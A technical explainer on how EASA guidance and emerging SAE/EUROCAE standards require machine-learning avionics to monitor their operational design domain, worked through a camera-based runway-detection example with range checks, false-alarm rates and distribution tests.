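# Monitoring the operational design domain of machine-learning avionics: what EASA, SAE and EUROCAE guidance requires

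## Why the inputs of a learned avionics function are monitored, and who writes the guidance

Avionics are the electronic systems of an aircraft, such as its navigation receivers, displays and autopilot. Engineers normally write down every rule that such a system follows. For a learned function, a computer instead fits a mathematical model to a large set of examples, and the model then handles inputs that nobody listed in advance. Its test results apply in flight only while the inputs resemble those examples. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, therefore asks the company applying for approval (the applicant) for a function that checks the inputs during operation and gives an alarm when they leave the conditions for which the applicant designed the model. EASA calls those conditions the operational design domain (ODD), which is roughly a list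 of parameters with the values each may take. The checking function is called an ODD monitor. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing an industry standard on the same subject.

The running example here is a camera function that locates the runway for a landing pilot. The camera takes several images a second. For each image, the model outputs the pixel positions of the runway's four corners, and ordinary geometry turns these into the aircraft's position relative to the runway. The application is realistic. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), the second issue of its concept paper on AI, includes among its use cases a visual landing guidance system studied with the company Daedalean. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) also uses vision for landing as its example of the demand for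 AI in aviation.

### Frozen models and unfamiliar inputs

The runway model is trained by supervised learning. Developers collect images from many approaches and label each with the true positions of the runway corners. The model is a formula with very many adjustable parameters. A learning algorithm runs the model on the images, uses a cost function to measure the distance between its output and the labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that distance. It repeats this until the improvement stops. The developers then test the model on labelled images held out of training.

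Developers freeze the model's parameters after training. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models whose parameters stay fixed from the time of approval, and excludes those that keep learning in service. Freezing makes approval possible because the model that flies is the one the applicant tested. However, a frozen model cannot adapt if an airport repaints its markings or snow covers the runway edges, because its parameters were fitted to earlier images.

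Some probability theory shows what the test result is worth. Suppose that the model misplaces the runway in a fraction $e$ of all the images that the design conditions would produce, and in a fraction $\hat e$ of $n$ test images drawn independently from those same conditions. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, limits how far apart the two can be:

$$\Pr(|\hat e - e| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$$

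With 10,000 independently drawn test images, the chance that the measured error rate is off by two percentage points or more is below one in a thousand. Successive frames of one approach are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames from fifty landings give a much weaker guarantee than one frame from each of 10,000 landings. The guarantee also applies only to the distribution the test images came from. If the developers gathered their data in daylight, it puts no limit on the error rate at night.

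Even a small share of unfamiliar inputs can raise the error rate far above the one measured in testing. In an invented example, the model errs on 1% of images like those in the test set and on 60% of images with a low sun behind the runway, which the test set lacked. If 5% of images in service are low-sun images, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 4%. That is four times the tested rate, and three quarters of the errors come from the low-sun images. The output does not reveal the problem, because the model returns four corners for any image, even one of a motorway.

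EASA considers the main difficulty with learned functions to be gaining enough confidence that a trained model will generalise, meaning that it will perform adequately on operational data that was not in its training data. Better and broader training data reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since nobody can collect every view of every runway, so something still has to check the inputs in flight.

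### What the monitor does, and its two errors

A runtime monitor runs alongside another function during operation and checks some property of it. An ODD monitor checks that function's inputs. For the runway function, it might compare the sun's elevation and the distance to the runway with the permitted ranges, or compare the image with the training images.

The monitor can miss an input outside the domain or raise a false alarm on one inside it. The missed-detection rate is the share of outside inputs that raise no alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of inside inputs that do, so neither depends on how often the aircraft meets unfamiliar conditions. Most detection methods produce a score, and the designer picks the threshold at which the score triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more outside inputs but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse, so improving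 both rates requires a better score.

A false-alarm rate that looks small can be unusable in a cockpit. At ten images a second, a three-minute approach yields 1,800 images, so a 1% false-alarm rate means an average of eighteen false alarms in an approach where nothing is wrong. The designer can require several alarms in a row before the pilot is warned, but this delays the warning and causes some missed detections. The problem is worse when out-of-domain images are rare. If one image in a thousand lies outside the domain and the monitor catches 90% of those, then at the same false-alarm rate it gives 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones among 100,000 images. Fewer than one alarm in ten is correct, and a pilot will soon learn to ignore them.

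Both errors concern the domain, and neither directly shows whether the model's answer is correct. An alarm is correct when the sun angle is outside the permitted range, even if the model finds the runway. The model may also misplace the runway on a clear afternoon well inside the domain, and the monitor should not raise an alarm in that case. An ODD monitor therefore checks whether the test results apply to the current conditions. Catching individual wrong answers takes other means, such as comparison with a second sensor.

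### How authorities approve conventional avionics

Approval starts with a safety assessment, in which the applicant classifies each failure condition by its worst effect. That effect determines how improbable the failure must be and how rigorously the applicant must develop the parts involved. The required level of rigour is called the development assurance level (DAL). For software, the details are in DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011 and EUROCAE issues as ED-12C. The figures below are for large aeroplanes.

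| Worst effect of the failure | Level | Probability limit per flight hour | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion | Every condition in a decision, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | Every decision, in both directions |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | Every statement |
| Minor | D | No analysis in numbers required | No set share of the code |

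The probability limits work for hardware because components wear out or break at rates that engineers can measure and combine in the safety assessment. Software doesn't wear out. A programming mistake is present from the first day and has its effect every time the triggering input occurs, so there is no comparable rate to measure, and DO-178C does not let an applicant derive a failure probability from the software's level. The applicant instead provides evidence of how the software was developed and tested. Engineers break each system requirement down into software requirements, then into requirements detailed enough to code from directly, and they trace every piece of code back to its requirement. Tests based on the requirements must then exercise the code to the extent that the level demands. Any code that can't be traced to a requirement, or that no test reaches, is a finding to resolve.

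This method fails at several points for a learned model. "Find the runway" is a good system requirement, but nobody can break it down into statements about pixels, which is why the function is learned. No single parameter of the model traces to a requirement. Test coverage also loses its meaning, because a neural network's code performs mostly the same multiplications and additions for every image. A test on one image may run nearly all of the code but show almost nothing about how the model will handle the next image. Even a model without coding mistakes gives wrong answers at some rate. As the low-sun example showed, that rate holds only for inputs that follow the tested distribution. An applicant who wants to use it in a safety assessment as a failure probability, which conventional software lacks, has to give some reason to believe that the inputs in flight follow that distribution. An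 ODD monitor is one obvious part of that reason.

Few dispute the mismatch. In a paper on its approach to AI, written for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) concedes that the behaviour of data-driven systems may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from level to level. The US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) also finds uncertainty about how to use and certify such systems with confidence.

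EASA keeps the requirements-based method for the system as a whole and uses what it calls learning assurance for the learned part. Learning assurance shifts the emphasis to evidence that the data are correct, complete and representative, and to evidence about the learning process and its verification. EASA applies it to the ML constituent, the part of the system that contains the learned model and the conventional pre- and post-processing around it.

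EASA will at first accept supervised learning only where the ML constituent contains no item at assurance level A or B, the two highest. For unsupervised learning, which works on data without labels, it will accept only level D. The applicant may not lower the assurance level of an item inside the constituent. A wrong position from the runway function close to the ground could be catastrophic if the pilot had nothing else for guidance. The function is therefore a candidate for approval only where the pilot has other means of landing safely and an error would be "major" at worst.

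### Who acts, the human or the system

Assurance levels grade the harm that a failure could do. EASA has a second scale for how much authority the AI has:

- At Level 1 the human carries out every action. The system adds to what the human perceives (1A) or helps in choosing a decision or action (1B).
- At Level 2 the system can choose and carry out actions itself, while the human oversees it and can override it at any time. At 2A the division of tasks follows a fixed pattern and serves the human's own goal; at 2B human and system share a goal and can redivide the tasks as they go.
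- At Level 3 the system has full authority, with a human safeguarding it from a distance (3A) or with no human involved (3B).

A runway function that only draws guidance on a display belongs to Level 1. If its output steers the aircraft while the pilot supervises, it belongs to Level 2. The level matters for the monitor because at Level 1 the pilot can simply disregard the display when an alarm is raised, whereas at Level 3B there is nobody to respond to an alarm. By 2026 EASA had also added a Level 0 below the others, for systems that process information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision.

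### Who writes the rules and the standards

EU regulations are the binding layer. Below them, EASA issues certification specifications, which contain the technical requirements for a type of product, and acceptable means of compliance (*AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems*, 2025). An acceptable means of compliance describes one way of meeting a rule that EASA has agreed in advance to accept. An applicant may propose another way but must then persuade EASA that it meets the rule.

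SAE International, based in the United States, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation equipment, publish good practice agreed by committees of experts, largely from industry. Neither body is an authority. SAE's *AIR4757 ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), a companion to the main standard on developing aircraft systems, tells readers to treat its contents as recommendations, not regulatory requirements. A standard gains official standing when an authority recognises it as a means of compliance. EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration have both recognised DO-178C in this way, and in practice nearly everyone who writes airborne software now follows it.

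The same thing could happen for machine learning. SAE's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 have worked together since 2019, with members from industry, universities and the authorities, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). They began with SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which reviews whether the existing standards suit a typical machine-learning development and what a new standard would need. Their main planned product is ARP6983/ED-324, a single text with both an SAE number and a EUROCAE number. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists it as under development.

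EASA has its own rulemaking task. Under the terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA plans to start from the 2024 concept paper and develop a general framework with generic means of compliance, then adapt it for each area of aviation. The task first produced a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which put draft rules out for comment before EASA decides on them. EASA presents it as a response to the EU's AI Act of 2024. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments had closed in March, that EASA had yet to respond to them, and that the proposal for the individual areas was still to come.

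For now, the most detailed European guidance on monitoring a learned function is in concept papers. Torens and Gupta put "mandatory supervision" of the operating conditions under certification guidance, which is a fair reading of what EASA wants, but the 2024 concept paper is not law, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. EASA may still refer to it in a Certification Review Item, which records how the agency and one applicant will settle a particular issue in one project. The concept papers also leave much to the applicant, because EASA sets objectives but, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out, does not specify the tools and processes for reaching them.

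The documents, in order of date, with their legal force:

- December 2011, DO-178C/ED-12C, on airborne software: an industry standard that authorities accept as a means of compliance.
- 30 April 2021, AIR6988 (ER-022 at EUROCAE), statement of concerns: an information report, with no legal force.
- 6 March 2024, EASA Concept Paper Issue 2: non-binding guidance that EASA can bring into a single project.
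- 12 December 2024, SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024) (ER-027 at EUROCAE), a taxonomy: an information report that sets no objectives.
- 1 August 2025, ARP6983/ED-324, the date on which EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments: a draft standard, with no legal force unless an authority recognises the final text.
- 10 November 2025, NPA 2025-07: draft specifications and means of compliance, with no force until EASA adopts them.
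- 3 June 2026, EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3 and further AI techniques: a non-binding draft, on which EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August.

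## Defining the domain that the monitor will check

An ODD monitor compares each input with a written description, so it can detect a departure only if the description covers it. EASA has the applicant describe the operating conditions at two levels. The operational domain (OD) sets out the conditions under which the whole AI-based system should work. The applicant then refines the OD into the ODD for the ML constituent, which lists more parameters and gives each a range and a distribution.

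### From the operational domain to the ODD

The applicant defines the OD under Objective CO-04, as part of the concept of operations. The concept of operations describes the system from its users' point of view, covering who they are, their goals, how they and the system divide the work, and how operations proceed, including when the system performs badly. For the runway function, the OD might specify daylight, clear weather, hard-surface runways and approaches at about three degrees. Aircraft makers already record conditions like these, but EASA introduced the term OD because the usual record is less formal than a learned function needs.

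Under Objective DA-03, the applicant defines the ODD parameters and traces each one to a matching OD parameter where one exists. In EASA's visual landing use case, the OD parameters are altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The ODD adds at least brightness and contrast, which pilots don't use to plan a flight but which affect the camera image, the model's only input. EASA also gives blur from camera vibration as an example. Some parameters, especially in computer vision, must be defined by their meaning because no single number captures them.

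The ranges below are invented for the runway function. Glide slope here means the aircraft's angle above the runway, measured from the touchdown point. Brightness is the average pixel value, from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

| Parameter | OD | ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.5 to 5 nautical miles | 0.5 to 3 nautical miles |
| Glide slope | 2.7° to 3.3° | 2.5° to 3.5° |
| Altitude above the runway | 140 to 1,760 ft | 130 to 1,120 ft |
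| Brightness | No number, only "daylight" | 40 to 220, but at least 80 beyond 2 nautical miles |

In this example, the ODD stops at 3 miles because a more distant runway covers too few pixels for the model to place its corners well. EASA allows applicants to limit the design in this way to the part of the OD where the model meets its requirements. Between 3 and 5 miles, the system should still work, but the model was not designed to. The applicant has to cover that stretch with another function or show no guidance there. A monitor that ran from 5 miles inwards would raise an alarm at the start of every normal approach.

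Glide slope, by contrast, has a wider range in the ODD than in the OD. EASA allows this in exceptional cases, to improve the model's performance. Training images from 2.5° and 3.5° give the model examples on both sides of every permitted approach, so the OD's lower limit of 2.7° is no longer at the edge of the training data. But the ODD monitor will not raise an alert at 2.6°, which is outside the OD. If the OD limit matters for safety, it needs a separate check.

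The brightness row contains a dependency: the lower limit rises with distance. EASA provides for such dependencies in both the OD and the ODD. Altitude depends on the other parameters even more strictly, because geometry fixes it. With distance $d$ and glide slope $\gamma$,

$$h = d\tan\gamma$$

At half a mile (3,038 ft), the permitted glide slopes correspond to altitudes of only 133 to 186 ft. An aircraft at 1,000 ft and half a mile would be within both the distance and altitude ranges, although it could not land from there. Its glide slope would be about 18°, which is outside the permitted range. A well-chosen parameter can thus make a forbidden combination of values detectable with a simple range check, and deleting a row that seems redundant can leave such a combination undetected.

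Real definitions look much like the invented one. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, define the ODD of a runway detector partly by a cone of approach positions that extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, at a vertical angle of 2.2° to 3.8° and no more than 4° to either side. They also limit the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw, and require, without numerical limits, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, clear daylight and no fog or rain. They checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic training images against the cone and the attitude limits, and 7,868, about 64%, were within them. They discarded the rest before training. Without that check, the model would have been trained partly on conditions that the monitor was supposed to reject.

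EASA expects several rounds of refinement, and suggests that the applicant could stop when the model or the constituent meets some of its performance requirements. An applicant who removes every condition in which the model does badly will get good test results, but the monitor will alarm for much of the flight. Tracing the ODD back to the OD lets a reviewer see how much of the intended operation remains.

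Objective DA-07 covers that review. Experts in integrating the affected system and in developing the ML constituent check whether the parameters, their ranges and their interdependencies are correct and complete. They also review the conditions defined by meaning, such as weather or time of year, and check whether the domain agrees with the functional requirements. Correctness is easier to check than completeness, because an expert can compare a 3-mile limit with test results, but no test of the listed parameters will show that one is missing. EASA also expects the parameters to come from industry standards, which would help, but such standards do not exist yet.

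### A format for the domain, and its limits

EASA specifies what the two domains should contain but not how to write them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), proposes a table adapted from ISO 34503, a standard for automated road vehicles. Each row lists an attribute, its value and unit, and whether it is included in the domain or excluded. The rows are grouped into scenery (whatever is fixed in place), environment (such as weather and radio links) and dynamic elements (the aircraft itself and other traffic). Any attribute missing from the table is assumed to have no effect on the system, and the applicant has to validate that assumption.

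For the ODD, the DLR researchers add a group for conditions that other parts of the system impose on the constituent. They also add two columns, which list each attribute's distribution and the sensor that supplies the attribute. Whoever builds the monitor should read the sensor column first, because the monitor can't directly check an attribute that has no source in flight. Weather is a typical example for a camera function. It must appear in the ODD and in the training images, but the aircraft may have no instrument that measures it along the line of sight.

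To fill in the ODD table, the developer goes through the OD row by row and asks whether the constituent's function depends on each attribute, and whether the attribute sets a physical limit or changes how the data are distributed. The developer then restates the remaining attributes in the form in which the model receives them. Next, the developer adds the sensors' own characteristics and other concepts that could affect learning, and searches standards and existing datasets for anything overlooked. Experts then review the table, as under DA-07.

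The DLR researchers tried this on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress large tables of advice to pilots. Its OD covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 ft. The network for climb and descent advice doesn't use absolute altitude, so the ODD instead gives the altitude difference between the two aircraft, from −10,000 to 10,000 ft. The difference can change by 10,000 ft in the 60 seconds that the system looks ahead if one aircraft climbs and the other descends at the OD's maximum of 5,000 ft per minute.

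For the network that gives turning advice, the DLR table has 16 attributes. An earlier ODD for the same task, from the EU research project MLEAP, has six. The DLR researchers point out that the shorter list omits aircraft type, so data from helicopters would count as inside the domain. A monitor built from that list would therefore accept helicopter data. But a longer list is not automatically better. The DLR table includes a pilot reaction time of exactly zero seconds and no GPS error, assumptions that simplify the research case but, taken literally, would put every real flight outside the domain.

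A more basic limit, which the table's creators acknowledge, is that it cannot express conditional ranges. It holds only the union of all the values an attribute may take. In the runway example, the brightness row would read "40 to 220", and the rule for distances beyond 2 miles would be left out. The table also cannot limit how fast or in what order values change. An applicant who uses this format has to write such rules elsewhere and make sure that the monitor's developers receive them.

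One alternative is to derive the permitted region from recorded data, which can contain dependencies that nobody thought to write down. The DLR researchers consider it unclear whether EASA would permit this. Several of them have nevertheless worked out a method. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, give each recorded state $x_i$ a bell-shaped score $\alpha_i(x)$, which is 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the scores as

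$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

and count a new state $x$ as inside the ODD when $\alpha(x)$ reaches a chosen threshold. The region follows the data around bends and holes. A simpler method is to draw the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that encloses all the data, but this also encloses any forbidden combinations that lie between permitted ones.

Christensen and colleagues compared the two methods by declaring one region of the collision-avoidance data off limits and measuring how often each method wrongly accepted points from it. The convex hull accepted 54.7% of those points and the new method accepted 4.2%. The new method's rate fell to 0.55% when the researchers also supplied examples from the forbidden region.

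In a separate test on the climb and descent data, the researchers set the threshold to reject at most 10% of valid states, but the method rejected about 41% of the test points inside the known ODD. The 10% limit applies to new data that resemble the recorded data, but many of the test points came from permitted regions that the recordings did not cover. A monitor built this way would raise false alarms in those regions. The derived domain also includes any unsafe condition that appears in the recordings. Christensen and colleagues therefore present the method as a supplement to expert knowledge. It seems most useful for finding dependencies that the experts then confirm and write down.

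### Names for data that doesn't fit

Once a domain exists on paper, its developers need words for the ways in which data can fail to match it. EASA defines these:

- An outlier is outside the range of at least one ODD parameter.
- A novelty is inside the ODD as written, but would have been outside if the applicant had described the domain correctly with at least one more parameter.
- An inlier is a value that wrongly appears inside the ODD because of an error in data management, such as a wrong unit.
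- A corner case has rare values of at least two parameters at once. If the function was never meant to handle it, it is an infeasible corner case and lies outside the ODD.
- Out-of-distribution (OoD) data come from a different distribution than the training data.

"Inlier" is the term most likely to mislead, because statisticians use it for a normal data point, while EASA uses it for an erroneous one that falls within the permitted range. Suppose a developer records an image taken at 1,500 ft, which is above the altitude limit in the runway example, but enters the altitude in metres as 457, so that it appears to be within the limit. Checking the altitude against the distance and glide slope would expose the mistake, since the three must satisfy the formula above. EASA wants the applicant to find and remove inliers during development.

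The first four terms compare data with the written domain, whereas OoD compares data with the training set, so the two comparisons can give different results. If Dario and colleagues had kept all their training images, more than a third would have been outliers, but similar images in flight would still have been in distribution. Conversely, an applicant may permit glide slopes up to 3.5° but collect hardly any images above 3.2°. An approach at 3.4° is then inside the ODD but unlike the training data.

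EASA's list has no clear name for an input that combines two common values allowed separately but not together. Such an input is not a corner case, because neither value is rare. It is an outlier only if "range" includes ranges that depend on another parameter. EASA's definition of the ODD supports that reading, but it would help for an applicant to state it, because a developer who reads the outlier definition literally will build a monitor that checks each parameter separately.

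*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest formal treatment of these categories. Kaakai and colleagues developed it with the ODD group of the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee, as a foundation for the committee's coming standard. They start from the kinds of data that a learned function can encounter, whereas carmakers usually build an ODD from driving scenarios. They sort the parameters into environmental ones such as wind or brightness, operational ones such as altitude and pitch, and system health. System health, which is easy to forget in a list that starts from flight conditions, covers conditions such as a failed sensor or, in the runway example, a dirty lens.

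In their scheme, each layer of the system receives its own share of the OD, so the model can have a smaller ODD than the constituent around it. The model's domain, InMOD, consists of the data used in development (InS, for in-sample) and the new data that the model must also handle in operation (OutS, for out-of-sample). The constituent's domain, InCOD, adds data that the constituent should deal with but the model should not process (OutMOD):

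$$\text{InMOD} = \text{InS} \cup \text{OutS}, \qquad \text{InCOD} = \text{InMOD} \cup \text{OutMOD}$$

The parts of each union do not overlap. Data that even the constituent should not process are called OutCOD, and the surrounding subsystem has to handle them. By definition, operational data include both InCOD and OutCOD, so the designers must plan for OutCOD inputs. A monitor inside the constituent separates InMOD from OutMOD data, and an alarm on OutMOD data means that the constituent is working as designed.

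Kaakai and colleagues illustrate this with a function used during take-off. The constituent's ODD covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 ft, but the model's ODD begins at 0 ft because the developers have too little data from airports below sea level. A take-off at Mach 0.4 and −1,300 ft is therefore an outlier for the model but a legitimate corner case for the constituent, so an applicant who calls a point "outside the ODD" needs to specify which ODD. Standing still at 15,000 ft is within the speed and altitude ranges, but it is an infeasible corner case because no runway is that high. The example also includes heavy cargo aircraft that exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off. If the function was meant to serve them, the written domain is too narrow, and the resulting outliers are evidence for widening it.

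Kaakai and colleagues define edge and corner cases differently from EASA. In an edge case, one parameter has a value at the limit of its permitted range under their definition, or a rare value under EASA's. In the runway example, 3 miles is an edge case under their definition, but it is a common value under EASA's because every approach from farther out passes through it. An applicant who promises to test "all edge cases" should therefore say which definition applies.

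### Four cases and a range check

The simplest monitor compares each parameter with a fixed minimum and maximum. The cases below test this range check against the invented ODD for the runway function.

| Case | Distance | Glide slope | Altitude | Brightness | EASA's category | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach at dusk | 1.5 miles | 3.0° | 480 ft | 25 | Outlier | Yes |
| Distant runway in dim light | 2.8 miles | 3.0° | 890 ft | 60 | Outlier, if ranges may depend on each other | No |
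| Snow over the markings | 1.5 miles | 3.0° | 480 ft | 190 | Novelty | No |
| Fleet that flies mostly in dim light | In range | In range | In range | In range | OoD data | No |

The approach at dusk is simple, because 25 is below the minimum brightness of 40.

The monitor accepts a distant runway in dim light because it checks distance and brightness separately, and each value is permitted on its own. The ODD forbids the combination, since it requires a brightness of at least 80 when the runway is more than 2 miles away. Adding that rule to the monitor takes one line of code, provided that the engineers who wrote the ODD passed the rule on to those who built the monitor.

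In the snow case, it is a sunny morning after a night of snowfall. The weather is clear, the image is bright but within limits, and the aircraft is where it should be. Only the markings are missing, and the ODD has no parameter for them. Kaakai and colleagues warn that a monitor may be unable to detect novelties at all. They argue that if developers could detect such data in operation, the relevant feature would already be among the parameters. This argument is sound for a monitor that checks only the listed parameters, but less convincing for one that compares the whole image with the training images, since that monitor might react to the snow even without a parameter for it. Whether it would react depends on the detection method and cannot be determined from the written ODD.

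After discovering the problem, the applicant could collect snowy images, retrain the model and bring snow into the domain. The applicant could also add "markings visible" to the ODD, which would turn the novelty into an outlier, but this would have no effect in flight unless the monitor could detect whether the markings were visible. Dario and colleagues faced the same problem with fog. Fog is an outlier in their case because their ODD explicitly excludes it, but their dataset has no weather information, so their ODD monitor checks only position and attitude. When they added artificial fog to the images, those values stayed the same and the monitor could not detect the fog.

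In the fleet case, as in the low-sun example, a different mix of images raises the error rate, but here every image is within the permitted ranges. Suppose the model errs on 4% of images with a brightness between 40 and 80 and on 0.5% of the rest. If these dim images make up 10% of the test set but 60% of the images of an operator that flies mostly on winter afternoons, the error rate rises from 0.85% in testing to 2.6% in service. A single image has no distribution, so the operator can detect this shift only from records of many flights. If the applicant publishes the error rate for each brightness band as well as the average, the operator can at least calculate the error rate for its own mix of images.

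*Coverage* has two meanings for training and test data. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) distinguishes completeness, which requires data from all combinations of conditions in the ODD, from representativeness, which requires the data to follow the distribution that the ODD prescribes. In the fleet case, the invented test set could be complete, with plenty of dim images at every permitted distance, and still not represent the winter operator.

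One way to check completeness is to divide the parameter space into boxes and count the data points in each, a method that *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) attributes to EASA. With five bands per parameter, four parameters give 625 boxes, which is manageable, but sixteen give more than 150 billion, most of which will be empty however much data the applicant collects.

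A monitoring team can check representativeness only against a written distribution. EASA's definition of the ODD includes a distribution for each parameter, and the DLR table has a column for it. In the collision-avoidance example, the researchers filled in that column only for attributes with a constant value, because the other distributions depend on data that the developers have not yet collected. Until the applicant completes the column, the team has nothing to compare the winter operator's records with.

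## What EASA asks the monitor to do, clause by clause

Five passages of Issue 2, EASA's 2024 concept paper, cover what the monitor should do with the ODD. Four are objectives, which state what the applicant should achieve, and one is a means of compliance (MOC). EASA calls its MOCs "anticipated" because it expects to complete them with results from research, certification projects and work on industry standards.

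| Passage | Subject | Question for the runway function |
|---|---|---|
| Objective DA-02 | Requirements for the ML constituent, with ODD monitoring and detection of OoD data as separate entries | Do the written requirements include both? |
| Objective EXP-05 | Monitoring of inputs against the ODD | Is the image bright enough at this distance? |
| Objective EXP-06 | Monitoring of outputs against performance boundaries | Could these four corners belong to a runway? |
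| Objective EXP-07 | Monitoring of confidence in the outputs | How sure is the model of the corner positions? |
| MOC SA-01-3 | Exposure to data outside the OD or ODD | How often will the camera meet such conditions? |

"EXP" stands for explainability, and an engineer who looks for the monitor only under safety assessment ("SA") will miss most of the material. The classification makes sense if the alarm is seen as information for a person deciding whether to trust an output. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns that an AI system at the limits of its ODD may stop answering or may invent an answer without alerting the user. The runway model would invent an answer, because it returns four corners for any image.

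EASA prints an anticipated MOC under EXP-07 but none under EXP-05 or EXP-06, so the applicant has an aim for the check on inputs but no described method. Research may not fill this gap soon. MLEAP, an EU study of how to approve machine-learning applications, is the main project EASA names as a source of further MOC. EASA says MLEAP dealt with generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness. All three affect the design of a monitor, but none is a method for checking inputs in flight.

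### Two entries in the requirements

Under DA-02, the applicant collects the minimum requirements for the ML constituent. Including the monitor in these requirements brings it into the conventional process, in which engineers trace each requirement to the design and test it. If a team adds a monitor late in the project without a requirement, its testers have nothing to test it against.

EASA lists ODD monitoring and OoD detection separately, which suggests that an applicant needs to do more than check that inputs are within the ODD's limits. In the earlier glide slope example, the ODD permitted approaches at 3.4° but the training set contained hardly any. An ODD check would accept such an approach, but an OoD check should raise an alarm.

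One function can make both comparisons, but writing two requirements still helps because the tests need different data. Engineers need inputs just inside and just outside the written limits to test the ODD check. For the OoD check, they need inputs that the ODD permits but that differ from the training images, and someone has to decide how different.

### An ability without a performance level

Under EXP-05, EASA expects applicants to give their systems "the ability to monitor" whether inputs stay inside the ODD. EASA attaches no missed-detection rate, false-alarm rate or time limit to this ability. Read literally, a monitor would satisfy EXP-05 even if it caught only one in a hundred inputs outside the ODD, or if it raised an alarm on every image. Any authority would reject both monitors, but it would have to base the rejection on the safety assessment or the human factors evaluation.

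The applicant has to set the numerical limits. For the runway function, a usable requirement would name the conditions to detect, the share of them that the monitor must catch, the maximum delay and the maximum number of false alarms. Suppose that pilots will accept one false alarm in 100 approaches. At 1,800 images per approach, that allows an average of at most one false alarm per 180,000 images. The monitor from the earlier example, with its 1% false-alarm rate, would raise 1,800 times too many. False alarms tend to cluster on neighbouring images, so the limit is better stated per approach than per image.

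EXP-08 implies that the monitor must be running, although "ability" could also suggest a function that the operator may leave switched off. Under EXP-08, the applicant has the monitoring results recorded, and a monitor produces results only while it runs.

Designers also need to settle where the monitor takes its inputs from. EXP-05 refers to the inputs of the AI-based system, but to the performance of the ML constituent inside it. Images usually go through some pre-processing between the camera and the model, which may correct the exposure. A dusk image with an average brightness of 25 could leave this step with a brightness of 120, within the permitted range of 40 to 220. The correction cannot restore detail that the camera never captured, so the model may still do badly. A monitor placed after the correction would accept the image, while one placed before it would raise an alarm.

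However, if the developers trained the model on corrected images, the OoD check should compare those images with corrected inputs rather than raw ones. The ODD table should therefore record where in the processing chain each parameter's limits apply.

### Two readings of "distribution"

EASA wants the monitor to check the ODD boundaries "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". Checking the range is straightforward, except where parameters depend on each other. Checking the distribution is harder, because a distribution describes how often values occur, and a single value has no frequency. The phrase can mean testing each input on its own or testing a sequence of inputs together.

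Under the single-input reading, the monitor asks how common an input like this one is. If $p(x)$ is the probability density that the ODD assigns to input $x$, it raises an alarm when

$$p(x) < \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. For example, 3.5° is a permitted glide slope and 215 a permitted brightness, but the two together might be so rare that the developers had little chance to test them. A range check would accept the pair and a density check might reject it.

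Rare inputs can be legitimate. A feasible corner case is part of the ODD, and the model is supposed to handle it. If the applicant sets $\tau$ to reject the rarest 1% of permitted inputs, the monitor will by construction raise false alarms on that 1%, in the unusual conditions where a pilot may most want help. If the applicant lowers $\tau$ until the false alarms are tolerable, the density check may add little to the range check. A sensible compromise is to set $\tau$ according to the amount of test evidence and to exclude from the ODD any combination that the applicant could not test adequately.

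Under the other reading, the monitor compares the frequencies in a series of inputs with the frequencies in the ODD. Suppose the ODD expects 10% of approaches to take place in dim light, and the operator reviews the last 20 approaches. The operator could treat six or more dim approaches as a departure. If the ODD is right, the number of dim approaches follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of a false alarm is

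$$\Pr(X \ge 6) = \sum_{k=6}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{20-k} \approx 1.1\%$$

If an operator flies 60% of its approaches in dim light, the same rule has a 99.8% probability of detecting the departure. If the true share is 15%, the probability is only about 7%. Twenty flights are enough to reveal a large shift, but detecting a small one takes a much longer record. The calculation assumes that the approaches are independent, which would not hold during a week of bad weather.

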